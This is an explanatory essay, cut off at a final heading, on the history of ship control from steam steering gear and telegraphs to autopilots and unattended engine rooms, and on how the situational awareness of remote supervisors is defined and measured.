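# Remote control of ships and the situational awareness of people who supervise autonomous systems

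## What situational awareness is, and who controlled a ship from where

Remote control of a ship means working its rudder and engines from somewhere other than beside them. Large modern ships are normally controlled this way. An officer on the bridge, the raised room used for navigation, moves a wheel or a lever, and machinery at the far end of the hull responds. Shipping took about 160 years to reach this point, and the practice is still changing. People now monitor or steer some ships from a remote operation centre, a control room ashore.

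To control a ship safely, the person in charge needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. One question in the history of ship control is whether people understood their ships less well as they moved away from the machinery and, later, from the sea.

People who supervise driverless taxis or AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with limited human direction), like those who supervise ships remotely, watch a machine indirectly and have to step in when it goes wrong. Ships offer an unusually long record of this kind of work. Control moved in stages, often decades apart, while the job of getting from one port to another without hitting anything stayed roughly the same. When a ship hits something, an official investigator often records what the people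 on the bridge believed at the time. But radar, satellite positioning and smaller crews arrived over the same decades, so the accident figures alone don't isolate the effect of moving the controls.

### Bridge, wheelhouse and engine room

On a sailing ship, the officer in command stood on the quarterdeck, towards the stern. The helmsman stood there too, because the wheel had to be close to the rudder, so the officer could give him steering orders from a few feet away. The move to steam separated the two men. The large housings over a paddle steamer's wheels blocked the captain's view, and the engineers needed somewhere to stand while they inspected the paddles. Builders therefore ran a raised walkway between the housings. This walkway was literally a bridge, and the name stayed in use after ships no longer had paddle wheels.

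The layout that followed divided the work among three places. The officer on the bridge decided course and speed. A helmsman in an enclosed wheelhouse turned the wheel to the officer's orders. Engineers below received speed orders by engine order telegraph, a dial that also showed their reply to the bridge, and then found the combination of steam pressure and revolutions that would give the officer what he had asked for. (The word "wheelhouse" needs some care, since on tugs and other small vessels people now use it for the bridge itself. In the older sense it is only the helmsman's enclosure.)

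Each person knew only part of the situation. The officer could see the water, the land and the other ships, but did not directly control the rudder or the engine. The helmsman steered from inside the wheelhouse, where he had a poorer view. The engineers had local feedback, which is what a person learns about a machine by being beside it or touching it, through force, sound, vibration, heat, smell and sight. For example, they may smell an overheating bearing before it seizes. But they had no view of the sea, and they learned what the ship was about to do from a pointer on a dial.

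### The three moves

Control of the ship then moved three times, and each move changed a different distance.

The move to the bridge shortened the chain of command by putting the steering and the throttle where the officer was. Before it, an officer who wanted the engine astern rang down an order, an engineer read it, acknowledged it and worked the valves, and the officer waited to see the result in the water. Each step could add a delay or a mistake. After the move, the officer pulled a lever or spoke to a helmsman standing a few steps away. Steering did move away from the wheelhouse, but that alone does not mean the officer lost information, because he had never felt the rudder through the wheel or listened to the engine from beside it.

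Other people may have lost information about the ship, and the officer may then have lost their reports. A helmsman who felt the wheel go heavy could say so, and an engineer who had to carry out an order could object that the engine would not stand it. The size of the gain depends on how much officers had relied on such reports and on what replaced them. The move also made it possible to steer one ship from several places, in which case the crew has to know which one is active.

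Engineers moved away from the machinery in two stages. They first left the engine room for a machinery control room with instruments. Later, on ships with unattended machinery spaces, they left the plant empty for set periods and relied on alarms to call them back. As a result, they lost local feedback. An engineer who once smelled hot oil now relies on a temperature reading, which is available only if a designer put a sensor in the right place.

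The move ashore takes all or part of the crew off the ship and away from the sea around it. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, describe what a ship handler uses on board: the sight of open water and of the direction of the waves, the slamming, rolling and pitching of the hull, and a feeling for how the ship's inertia will carry it through a turn. Together with experience, these make up ship sense, a handler's feel for the vessel's motion and response. Ashore, all of it has to pass through sensors and a data link to a screen. This makes the move ashore close to the opposite of the move to the bridge, though the two are easy to confuse because an operator with a joystick in an office is as close to the controls as an officer on a bridge.

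This last move has only begun. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers cargo ships under remote or autonomous operation. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. According to the IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), few ships yet sail without a crew or under remote operation, though trials are becoming more common, and a mandatory version should enter into force in 2032. In Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency described the role of remote operators as growing when it introduced a pilot scheme to train them (MCA, 2025).

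Under the code, a national authority may treat a remote operation centre as directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space. This is a sensible way to apply the existing watchkeeping rules to people ashore, but it doesn't change what they can see or feel. IMO seems to recognise this, since it allows the master to work from ashore but says the master should be on board if anyone else is.

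### Three levels of awareness

The usual definition of situational awareness comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. IMO's code has the same three parts and applies them to the condition of the ship's own systems as well as to its surroundings. That addition matters for remote control because a remote crew is away from the ship's machinery as well as its surroundings.

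For example, a cargo ship is coming up a river at eight knots with a bend ahead, and the officer orders starboard rudder. Perception, Level 1, is seeing that the rudder indicator still reads zero and the bow is not swinging. Comprehension, Level 2, is realising that the steering gear has failed or another station has control of it, rather than that the ship is just slow to turn in the current. Projection, Level 3, is working out when the ship will hit the bank. At eight knots it covers about 250 metres a minute, so if the bank is 500 metres off, the officer has about two minutes to stop the engine and let go an anchor.

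Awareness can break down at any of these points. An officer busy with traffic may never look at the indicator, and one who does look may think the gauge is faulty. An officer may also know that the steering has failed but misjudge how much river is left. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, treated attention and working memory as critical limits on situational awareness. An extra instrument therefore helps only if someone has attention to spare for it.

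Charles Billings of Ohio State University, in the opening commentary to Garland and Endsley's proceedings, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), took up Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness, which is useful for judging the three moves. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, and nobody has it. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could reach with the information available. Actual awareness is what a fallible person has at a given moment. If trained people regularly fall short of the attainable, Billings argued, the fault lies in how the system presents its information or in their training. If the attainable falls too far short of the ideal, it is usually because a designer left information out, either without thinking or to stop the operator interfering, and more training won't help. On a ship with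 no rudder indicator in view, even the most attentive officer has to wait to see whether the bow moves. Taking people away from machinery or the sea lowers the attainable level unless instruments make up for what they no longer sense directly.

Some researchers doubt that the concept is sound. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, quotes Nadine Sarter and David Woods's objection that situational awareness is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Other critics say that the three levels break up a circular process, in which expectations guide what a person looks for and what the person finds changes those expectations. Another school holds that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and instruments rather than to any one person, a description that fits the old steamship rather well.

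Billings raised a more practical worry, that explanations based on situational awareness can be circular. Saying that a ship ran aground because the officer lost situational awareness explains nothing if the grounding is the only evidence of the loss. The term therefore helps explain an accident only when an investigator can identify which fact the officer missed, misread or failed to project, and can show this with evidence other than the accident itself.

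### How researchers measure it

The best-known method of measuring situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, asks questions about it and checks the answers against the simulation's true state. On a ship simulator, the questions might be what the current rudder angle is, which of the two vessels ahead has to give way, and where the participant's ship will be in three minutes. In a rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running while the experimenter asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how quickly it comes. Participants can put off a question until they are less busy and can look up the answer on their displays, so a good score may partly reflect a light workload.

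Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice. In one large review, it detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. These figures deserve some caution because the review was Endsley's own, and calculating them means assuming that the expected differences existed. Researchers also disagree about whether the freezes disturb the people being tested.

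Self-ratings are easier to collect. After the exercise, participants score their own awareness on a scale, most often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Most studies that compared these scores with answers to direct questions found no significant correlation. Endsley attributes this to people reporting their confidence and workload. Participants who did well also tend to rate their awareness highly, even when it was poor. A more basic problem is that the officer on the river who has not noticed the dead rudder has no reason to give himself a low rating. Self-ratings are therefore weakest in the case that matters most for remote supervision, when a person wrongly feels well informed.

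Researchers can also introduce a fault, such as a steering failure, and record whether the participant notices it, after how many seconds, and what he does. These measures are easy to interpret and bear directly on safety, but they capture performance, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* cautions that performance and awareness may differ. An officer may understand the failure at once and still hit the bank because the ship is too heavy to stop, or may avoid the bank by luck. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Eye trackers record where a person looked, which provides evidence about perception but little about comprehension.

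Endsley published her definition of situational awareness in 1988, long after ships' controls had reached the bridge. Evidence about the earlier moves therefore has to come from equipment design, rules and accident investigations. These sources can show what an officer could have known from a given position much better than what any particular officer had in mind.

### Remote, supervisory and autonomous

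People often use these words as if they were points on a single scale. They answer different questions.

"Remote control" describes where the person is. Engineers have long used the phrase for bridge control of the main engine, since the bridge is remote from the engine. IMO's term "remote operation" covers only control from outside the ship.

Supervisory control means starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. This definition comes from the standard account, Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council. The supervisor sets a goal, a computer does the continuous work of reaching it, and the supervisor watches, diagnoses trouble and intervenes when needed. The term describes the person's task rather than their location, so an officer who sets a heading on an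 autopilot from the bridge is doing supervisory control.

| | Works the controls directly | Supervises an automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Aboard | Helmsman steering by hand | Officer watching an autopilot |
| Ashore | Operator steering with a joystick | Operator watching several ships follow planned tracks |

Autonomy is about which decisions the machine makes. IMO counts a process as autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. IMO defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, or carrying out the decision. A ship might therefore have an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and an engine that people run by hand. This is one reason the international vocabulary in a glossary from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) advises against using "autonomous" on its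 own. The same vocabulary has a term for automation located in the control centre ashore, so an autonomous controller need not be on the ship.

An autonomous ship in this sense still has a supervisor. IMO wants every ship to have a human master in every mode of operation, and crew and remote operators to be ready at all times to take over from the automatic functions. Kei (2026), a vice president of the ship classification society ABS, says in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's attention has shifted from ships with nobody aboard towards supervised and remotely supported operation. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes vessels that navigate themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need help, with one shore crew able to monitor several vessels at once. If this is right, most of the people who move ashore will supervise ships rather than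 steer them remotely.

Supervisors risk being out of the loop, meaning that they have stopped taking part in a task and are slow to notice, understand or correct its failures. Distance alone doesn't cause this. An operator steering by joystick from shore is in the loop, even if the picture on the screen is poor, while an officer standing near the wheel can fall out of it after three quiet hours on autopilot.

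A person can also be out of the loop from the moment they join. Man and colleagues ran simulator trials of a shore control centre with four master mariners and an engineer. An operator watched six ships and called in a captain when one got into difficulty. The captain was meant to make the final decision, but arrived with no awareness of the situation and had to build it from conversation and shared displays during the emergency. The trials show how this can happen, but with so few participants and only prototype software, they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in service. IMO's code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" before a crew member or remote operator takes over. On the river, with the rudder not working and the bank 500 metres away, there are two minutes to act, and a captain who joins late has to spend part of that time finding out which ship is in trouble.

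## 1850s to 1930s: power steering, the engine telegraph and the first autopilots

When ropes or chains join the wheel to the rudder, a helmsman steering by muscle alone can judge the rudder's angle from the turns he has put on the wheel, and the force of the water against it from the pull on the spokes. He hardly needs a rudder indicator. As ships grew, the pull became too strong for one man. An account in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes describes crews lashing three to five men to the wheel in rough seas, often to little effect, and steersmen being left crippled. On an armoured cruiser at full speed, the gear sometimes needed a hundred men, according to the engineer's obituary in *John Macfarlane Gray* (Grace's Guide). Any one of those men can hardly have had much feel for the rudder, so the biggest ships had probably lost some of this local feedback before they had steam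 steering gear.

### Making the rudder follow the wheel

Steam could easily supply the force to turn a rudder, but controlling it was harder. In the simplest arrangement, a handle opens a valve and an engine turns the rudder for as long as the valve stays open. The position of the handle shows whether the rudder is moving, but not where it is. To put on 10 degrees of rudder, the helmsman has to shut the valve at the right moment. He can't feel the rudder, and the bow of a heavy ship is slow to swing, so he puts on too much before he sees his mistake, and then overcorrects the other way.

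In his patent *Electric steering-gear* (1894), the American inventor Frank Dyer wrote that people had tried opening and closing the steering engine's valve by electricity but had given up the method because the steersman could not tell how far or how fast the rudder was moving. Ships steered this way "kept constantly swerving from one side to the other". As a patent applicant, Dyer had a reason to criticize earlier devices, but Gray had reached much the same view in the 1860s. Gray recalled that other people had already made controls in which a person put a handle where he wanted something to move, and that he himself saw this "would not do for steering".

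Gray designed his gear for the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day, after a serious accident aboard. He patented it in 1866, and its first trial, in March 1867, was a success. His answer was to let the rudder itself close the valve. Suppose the helmsman turns the wheel to 10 degrees. The wheel acts on one side of a differential screw, a mechanism that responds to the difference between two movements, and the screw opens the steam valve. The engine starts to push the rudder over. A linkage carries the rudder's movement back to the other side of the screw, which gradually closes the valve again. At 10 degrees the two movements cancel, the valve shuts and the engine stops. In symbols:

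valve opening = *k* × (wheel angle − rudder angle)

where *k* is a constant set by the gearing. If a sea then knocks the rudder back to 7 degrees, a difference of 3 degrees reappears, the valve opens and the engine drives the rudder out to 10 again. The helmsman does nothing.

This is follow-up control, in which the rudder moves to the angle set on the wheel and stops there. Engineers call such a device a servomechanism, a name coined by the Frenchman Jean Joseph Léon Farcot, who had the same idea independently. Follow-up control restored one of the two things the helmsman had lost, the ability to read the rudder's angle from the wheel, as long as the gear was working.

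The helmsman could not feel the force on the rudder. Dyer complained that a steam wheel turned as easily in heavy weather as in light. If a wave struck the rudder just as the helmsman was putting it hard over, he would have no idea, and the engine would keep pushing against the wave until the chains to the tiller broke, leaving the ship adrift. Dyer made this less likely by moving the engine to the stern, where the chains could be shorter and stronger, but he didn't try to restore the feel of the wave. He also put a bell in the pilot house that rang if the new electric circuit failed.

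Another American patent, *Improvement in steering apparatus*, described a connection from the engine back to the hand wheel. As the engine moved the rudder, the wheel on deck turned by itself and served as a "tell-tale" of the rudder's speed and angle. When the rudder came hard over, the helmsman felt the engine pulling at the wheel. The designer had deliberately provided this feedback through touch rather than sight.

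### The telemotor

Gray's gear still needed a connection between the wheel and the engine's valve. On many ships this was a long run of rods and gears that might pass through the coal bunkers, where coal or rats could jam it. The hydraulic telemotor replaced the rods with narrow pipes full of water, mixed with glycerine to keep it from freezing. Turning the wheel pushed a piston on the bridge, and the liquid moved a matching piston near the stern, which worked the steering engine's valve.

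In *Discussion on "The Telemotor"*, Gibbons (1910) answered marine engineers' questions about the version his firm made. On the liner *Lusitania* the telemotor's pipe was 810 feet long, and an eight-year-old boy had put the rudder hard over at full speed. Gibbons found it hard to persuade people that the telemotor only controlled the engine that steered the ship. The distinction matters when liquid leaks, because the rudder follows the telemotor's stern piston. If the helmsman holds the wheel hard over, liquid can seep past the leather seals while springs push that piston back towards the centre. The wheel might then stand at 35 degrees with the rudder at 30, and bringing the wheel back by 35 degrees would move the rudder 5 degrees past the centre.

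The makers dealt with this by adding a bypass that opened whenever the wheel passed through its central position. Liquid could then flow freely between the two sides, and the springs put the wheel and the rudder back in step. Gibbons, who was selling the equipment, had never heard of a leak that put them seriously out of step. The correction depends on the wheel passing through the centre, which happens all the time when a helmsman is steering, so a small error doesn't last.

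A British warship once had an engine order telegraph that worked on the same principle, and its pointer in the engine room tended to creep back to the centre. A telegraph may stay at one order for days, with nothing to correct this drift. The centre of a typical dial is "stop", so a leak could slowly change an order for full ahead into an order to stop the engine.

### What the telegraph's reply proves

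Engine order telegraphs date from the 1850s, and most used chains, wires or electricity. To order half astern, the officer moves a handle on the bridge to that position on the dial. Bells ring at both ends and a pointer in the engine room moves to "half astern". The engineer moves his own handle to match, which stops the bells and moves a second pointer on the bridge. The officer can then compare the engineer's reply with the order he gave.

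The engineer's reply lets the officer on the bridge notice when an order never arrived or the engineer misread it, without either of them having to shout over the machinery. If the engineer reads "half ahead" by mistake, the two pointers on the bridge show different orders and the officer can ring again.

A matching reply shows only that the engineer received the order. He may set his handle correctly and then run the engine the wrong way, or the engine may fail to start. The pointer on the bridge would show neither failure, because it is connected to the engineer's handle and not to the propeller shaft. To learn what the engine is doing, the officer needs an instrument that measures the shaft's speed and direction, or he has to watch the water.

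Gray's gear differed from the telegraph in that its feedback came from the rudder itself. But the telegraph had an engineer in the loop who, unlike a valve linkage, might notice that the engine had not obeyed and report it.

### Steering without a wheel

By the early twentieth century, designers had several ways to make a rudder follow a wheel. Marine Review's *Electric Steering Gear* (1900) described a gear with follow-up control. The US Navy then tried steering gear without follow-up control.

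In 1913 the U.S. Naval Institute published an account by an officer who had served on the electrically steered cruisers USS *Chester* and USS *Des Moines*. He admitted to a "queer sensation" on first taking charge of a ship with no wheel. The navy had originally required follow-up control on the *Des Moines*, but during trials engineers added a simple lever on the bridge that needed only four small wires to the stern, and the crew came to steer with it. The navy remained doubtful because, after long usage, it still believed follow-up was essential, so it fitted the *Chester* with the lever alone and removed her steam gear. Shortly afterwards, in April 1912, the *Chester* put to sea to meet the *Carpathia*, which was carrying the *Titanic*'s survivors.

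This was non-follow-up control. While the helmsman held the lever to one side, an electric motor kept moving the rudder. When he let go, a spring returned the lever to the centre and the rudder stopped where it was. Switches cut the motor at either end of the rudder's travel. A helm angle indicator beside the lever was his only direct sign of the rudder's position. The officer thought it an advantage that the rudder would stop moving if the helmsman were shot. It would not return to midships, however, so the ship would go on turning. (On a telemotor, the springs brought a released wheel back to the centre and the rudder with it.)

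He reported that the ship steered more accurately than with steam, using small rudder angles, and that the helmsmen all preferred the lever to the old wheel. This is one enthusiastic officer's account, with no measurements of how well the ships kept their course. The navy had also replaced a steam engine that had slack in its connections with an electric motor that responded almost instantly. Because it made this change at the same time as it replaced the wheel with a lever, most of the improvement may have come from the motor.

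The report also contradicts itself about which way the helmsman pushed the lever. Helm orders at that time referred to the tiller, which points the opposite way from the rudder blade, so "starboard your helm" turned the ship to port. The officer first wrote that the helmsman obeyed this order by pushing the lever to starboard, but later wrote that the helmsman pushed it in the direction the ship was to go, which would be port. A helmsman who confused the two directions would have to notice the mistake on the indicator or wait for the bow to swing the wrong way.

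In tests on the *Chester*, the rudder took about 20 seconds to move from hard over on one side to hard over on the other. The report doesn't give the angle, but if hard over was 35 degrees, the rudder moved 70 degrees at an average of 3.5 degrees a second. Holding the lever for three seconds would then move the rudder about 10 degrees. Near midships it would move further, because the load there was lighter and the motor ran faster.

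If the indicator fails, a helmsman with follow-up control can no longer check that the gear is working, but if it is, the rudder is at the angle he set on the wheel. With the lever, he has to work out the angle by counting the seconds of each movement and keeping a running total. Misjudging one movement by half a second puts him out by nearly 2 degrees. After ten movements with random errors of that size, he would typically be 5 or 6 degrees out, so on a ship that steers with small angles he may not know which side of midships the rudder is on. He can find out by holding the lever over until the rudder must have reached its limit, but this turns the ship hard. A stuck indicator is worse than a blank one, because the helmsman sees no movement, assumes the rudder is slow to respond and holds the lever longer.

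A helmsman using the lever needs the rudder indicator for ordinary steering, but with follow-up control he needs it mainly to detect faults. In a comment printed with Middleton's *Steering Gear* (1956), the Royal Navy's engineer-in-chief responded to a suggestion that a joystick replace follow-up control. He argued that a joystick would require an efficient rudder indicator, and that a device that measures the rudder's angle might as well also stop the rudder at the right place, as follow-up gear does.

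Middleton's article also describes the steering position on the aircraft carrier HMS *Eagle*, nine decks below the bridge. The Royal Navy had moved its helmsmen off the bridge about twenty years earlier because they were too exposed there. In its big warships, this separated the helmsman from the officer again and left him with no view of the sea. He could still steer because follow-up control made the rudder match the wheel's position, so he needed only an order, a compass and the wheel.

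The *Chester* had three steering stands, one on the bridge, one in the chart house and one beside the motor. A selector switch on the main control panel connected only one at a time, so two helmsmen could not give the rudder contradictory orders. The switch did not by itself prevent a crew from mistaking which stand was live, as the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* did in 2017. The *Chester*'s panel was in the motor compartment near the stern, and the officer mentions no light or dial on the bridge that showed the switch's setting. A helmsman could check whether a stand was live by moving its lever and watching the indicator.

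### Minorsky and the automatic helmsman

In all these systems a person still decided how much rudder to use. An autopilot takes over that decision for a ship on a steady course. Designers had wanted one since the first steam steering gears, but they couldn't sense the position of a magnetic compass needle without disturbing it. The gyrocompass solved this problem by using a spinning wheel instead of a magnet. The American inventor Elmer Sperry filed a patent for an automatic steering system in 1914.

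Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian naval engineer who had emigrated to the United States, gave the clearest early analysis of steering in a 1922 paper. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) sets out its argument. Minorsky thought that good steering depended on timing the rudder from observation more than on intuition, and that mathematics could therefore describe it.

A good helmsman does three things. If the ship swings off course, he puts on rudder to bring her back. As she returns he eases the rudder and then "meets" her, putting on a little opposite rudder to stop the swing before she goes past her course. And if a steady wind keeps pushing the bow to one side, he learns to carry a few degrees of rudder all the time. Minorsky's rule has a term for each:

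*ρ* = *m* ∫*α* d*t* + *n* *α* + *p* (d*α*/d*t*)

Here *ρ* is the rudder angle, *α* is the number of degrees the ship is off course, and *m*, *n* and *p* are constants that set the strength of each response. A positive *ρ* turns the ship back toward its course when *α* is positive.

The middle term, *nα*, applies more rudder the further the ship is off course. Used alone, it works passably on a small vessel but badly on a large one, because a ship's inertia grows faster with size than the water's resistance to turning. A large ship swinging back therefore overshoots its course. In his patent *Automatic steering device*, Minorsky wrote that a ship steered by compass alone would follow a zigzag, because the rudder would always act too late.

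The last term, *p*(d*α*/d*t*), depends on how fast the ship is swinging and produces the easing and meeting. With *n* = 1 and *p* = 10 seconds, values chosen only for illustration, a ship 4 degrees off course and not yet swinging gets 4 degrees of rudder. If it is 4 degrees off but already coming back at half a degree a second, the last term contributes −5 degrees and the total is −1, so the rudder has crossed to the other side before the ship is back on course.

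The first term adds up the deviation over time. Suppose the ship needs 3 degrees of rudder to hold its course in a steady wind. With *n* = 1 and no first term, the ship has to stay 3 degrees off course, because only a 3-degree deviation produces that much rudder. With the first term, the rudder angle keeps growing until the ship is back on course, and by then this term supplies the 3 degrees by itself.

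Minorsky also worked out that when signals arrive late, the delay in the middle term works against the damping that stops a swing, and a long enough delay makes the steering unstable. An autopilot that reacts to an old heading can make the swing worse, much as a human helmsman would.

In the patent, Minorsky went beyond imitating the helmsman. The compass, he wrote, shows the helmsman how far the ship has turned, but the ship's angular acceleration, or how quickly its turn is speeding up or slowing down, "entirely escapes" his notice. This acceleration is useful to know because it shows the balance of forces on the ship before they have moved it far. Minorsky was promoting his own invention, but he had some grounds for comparing people with instruments. In 1916, while serving in the Russian Navy, he had measured how well the human eye detects slow rotation to compare it with his gyrometer,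 an instrument that measures the speed of a turn.

Minorsky tested an automatic gear on the battleship USS *New Mexico* in 1923. Bennett points out that it left out the full rule's term for steady winds, even though Minorsky's paper had called devices without that term impractical. When the gear responded only to deviation and turning speed, the ship settled into a yaw of 2 degrees either way. He then added a response to angular acceleration, which improved the steering dramatically, and the rudder moved no more than 2 or 3 degrees. Minorsky thought a stronger response to turning speed might also have helped, and chose acceleration because it was easier to install, so the trial doesn't show that the ship needed it. The trial does show that the gear could steer better by using angular acceleration, which, if Minorsky was right, no helmsman perceived.

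The trial also showed that the bridge's rudder indicator could not register movements of less than 5 degrees, so its pointer did not move while the automatic gear was steering at its best. Anyone supervising the gear by that dial could not have told whether the rudder was making constant small corrections or had stopped.

The navy removed the gear after the tests. Captain H. S. Howard later explained that the crews at sea were "strenuously opposed" to automatic steering. Meanwhile, Sperry's autopilot sold widely to merchant ships. It applied opposite rudder to stop a swing, using a method that a director of the company called "an unscientific dodge" and had tried and failed to calculate. In 1937 Minorsky worked out that this method made the rudder respond to angular acceleration.

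## From 1961: engines controlled from the bridge and engine rooms left unattended

By the late 1930s an autopilot could keep a merchant ship on course, but the officer still sent engine orders by telegraph to engineers, who kept watch beside the machinery day and night. From the 1960s, bridge control let the officer operate the main engine directly, and alarms replaced most of the engineers' watchkeeping.

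### The first ships and the reasons for them

The Japanese cargo ship *Kinkasan Maru* (1961) had a console on the bridge from which an officer could operate its diesel engine. It also had a machinery control room low in the engine room for its engineers. According to MarineLink, it was the first ship to have both.

The Danish tanker *Selma Dan* went further, running from April 1964 with nobody on watch in the engine room. The officer controlled the main diesel from the bridge, and an alarm called the engineers if something went wrong. According to an account of these early ships published by the U.S. Naval Institute in the 1960s, it needed no control room because nobody kept watch below. The *Finnmaid*, a Finnish cargo ship of the same period, could run with its machinery unattended through the night.

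The first American ship with bridge control, the steamship *Mormacargo*, sailed on 29 July 1964. Her design was more cautious. Officers could work the throttle from the bridge or still send orders below by telegraph, and one engineer stayed on watch at a console with a data logger that printed the plant's readings. Eight similar ships followed within a year.

Labour cost was the main motive. The *Mormacargo* carried 35 people, while a conventional cargo ship, the *American Challenger*, carried 49. The smaller crew cut the monthly wage bill from $48,964 to $37,304, saving about $140,000 a year on a ship that cost some $10.3 million to build. Harry Benford, a professor of naval architecture at the University of Michigan, thought that owners underestimated the saving. He estimated that an unlicensed seaman cost about three times his wages and benefits once food, cabins, insurance and medical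 claims were included.

Owners also hoped to reduce human error. In one year, about 100 general cargo ships had suffered roughly $250,000 of machinery damage attributed to "crew negligence". That is about $2,500 a ship, less than 2% of what the *Mormacargo*'s smaller crew saved in wages. The figure covers only machinery, and a breakdown can also keep a ship in port for days, but the gap is wide enough to show that saving wages was the stronger motive.

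Some of the 14 missing people had worked outside the engine room, where automatic mooring winches, longer-lasting coatings and a rearranged galley removed work. *Crew Size and Maritime Safety* (1990), a study by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes how American engine rooms emptied in steps. Automatic boiler controls removed the firemen from the watch in 1964. In the early 1970s, central controls and a throttle on the bridge removed the oilers too, leaving one engineer alone on each watch. Slow-speed diesel engines, which were easier to automate fully than steam plants, then allowed owners to take that engineer off watch. A typical American steamship of the 1960s had a crew of 45, while by the late 1980s some Japanese ships sailed with 11.

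### What the engineer at the controls had done

Moving one lever on the bridge replaced a series of tasks for the engineer. Many large diesels drive the propeller directly, with no reverse gear. To go astern, an engineer cut off the fuel, let the shaft slow down, reset the engine's timing for the opposite rotation, turned the engine over backwards with compressed air and then restored the fuel. He also judged how quickly he could do this without damaging the machinery.

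Current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a single control device on the bridge for each propeller. Moving the device must trigger all the associated steps automatically, and moving it too fast must not overload the machinery. This limit reliably does part of the job of the engineers who used to object when an order would damage the engine. But an engineer who was told that the ship was about to hit a pier could also decide that the engine was worth risking.

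In *MCR or Bridge Control* (1986), Heemskerk, a Canadian naval officer, examined the change for the Royal Navy. Heemskerk noted that many users of civilian bridge systems found that the equipment did not do what the officer of the watch wanted. For example, a speed controller might make the machinery surge, which displeased both the officer and the engineers. Crews often stopped using such systems, and the work went back to the engineers, whose number the owner had already cut because the ship had bridge control.

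Heemskerk also pointed out that the officer and the engineer need different information from an alarm. An officer about to cross a shipping lane wants to know whether he still has power and whether he can switch to other machinery. The engineer wants to know which pump has failed and what its pressure was beforehand. A single light marked "engine fault" gives either of them little of this information. Bridge control let the officer change the ship's speed quickly, but it didn't give him an engineer's understanding of what might prevent the change.

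### One night with nobody in the engine room

The main international requirements for unattended machinery spaces are in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and came into force in September 1984. Their governing principle is that the ship must be as safe as one with people in the engine room. National laws repeat the requirements, sometimes in more detail.

Suppose the engineers on a diesel cargo ship crossing an ocean have worked a normal day, and one of them is on duty for the night. Late in the evening he inspects the machinery one last time. *Second engineer Guidance of technical responsibilities*, from the crewing website JobMarineMan, advises doing this no earlier than 23:00, so that the machinery has been checked recently when the unattended period begins.

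The engineer also prepares the engine room to run unattended. A checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* tells him to put the engine on bridge control, confirm that the standby generators are ready and check that the officer can start the fire pumps from the bridge. No alarm should be active or isolated unless the chief engineer has authorised it. Then he makes sure that the engine room is empty, tells the bridge and locks the entrances.

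In an unattended engine room, sensors regularly measure temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, and the control system compares each reading with a limit. If a generator's cooling water gets too hot at 02:10, a horn sounds and a light comes on in the control room, but nobody is there. Canadian law, in Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces*, therefore requires the alarm to be connected to the engineers' cabins through a selector switch. The switch can be set to the cabin of whoever is on duty, but it cannot disconnect all the cabins. The alarm also sounds in the engineers' public rooms, and on the bridge if the officer there needs to act or pay attention.

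If the fault is immediately dangerous, a separate safety system acts before anyone arrives. SOLAS requires it to shut down the affected part of the plant and raise an alarm. It may stop the propulsion only in cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion. The reason is that a ship close to rocks may be in more danger from a stopped engine than from a damaged one. For less serious faults, designers often have the system slow the engine first, which reduces the load and leaves the officer with some power.

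The duty engineer has to go to the control room to acknowledge the alarm. If he doesn't do so within a set time, the alarm also sounds in the other engineers' cabins. The American version of this rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), bases the time limit on how long an engineer needs to get to the control station from the machinery or from his accommodation. The other engineers are also called if the alarm system loses its normal power supply, because they could otherwise mistake its silence for a sign that nothing was wrong.

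An engineer who goes below alone at night could be hurt without anyone knowing. JobMarineMan's *Ship jobs during technical responsibilities* (2025) tells the engineer to inform the officer on the bridge before going down, telephone at least every 20 minutes or use a "dead man" alarm, and report again on leaving. The procedure shows how much the arrangement depends on the one officer who is awake, although a crewing website is not a strong source for what crews do.

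The New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (1989) require the light for each fault to stay on until the fault is corrected. Canadian law also requires that acknowledging one alarm not block another. Otherwise, an engineer who silenced the generator alarm might miss a fire pump failing ten minutes later.

Unattended engine rooms need their own fire arrangements because a person there might smell smoke well before a detector does. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) called for a fire alarm that looked and sounded different from every other alarm, and that both people on the bridge and a responsible engineer would notice. It also called for tests with simulated smoke or flame while the engine and ventilation ran under different conditions. A detector that works in still air may miss smoke when fans blow it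 away.

If the alarms or automatic controls fail, the crew may have to resume watches in the engine room. The National Academies reported that the US Coast Guard required ships with automated engine rooms to carry enough people to do this round the clock. The number of engineers aboard therefore depended partly on how many the ship would need if the automation failed.

### What engineers lost

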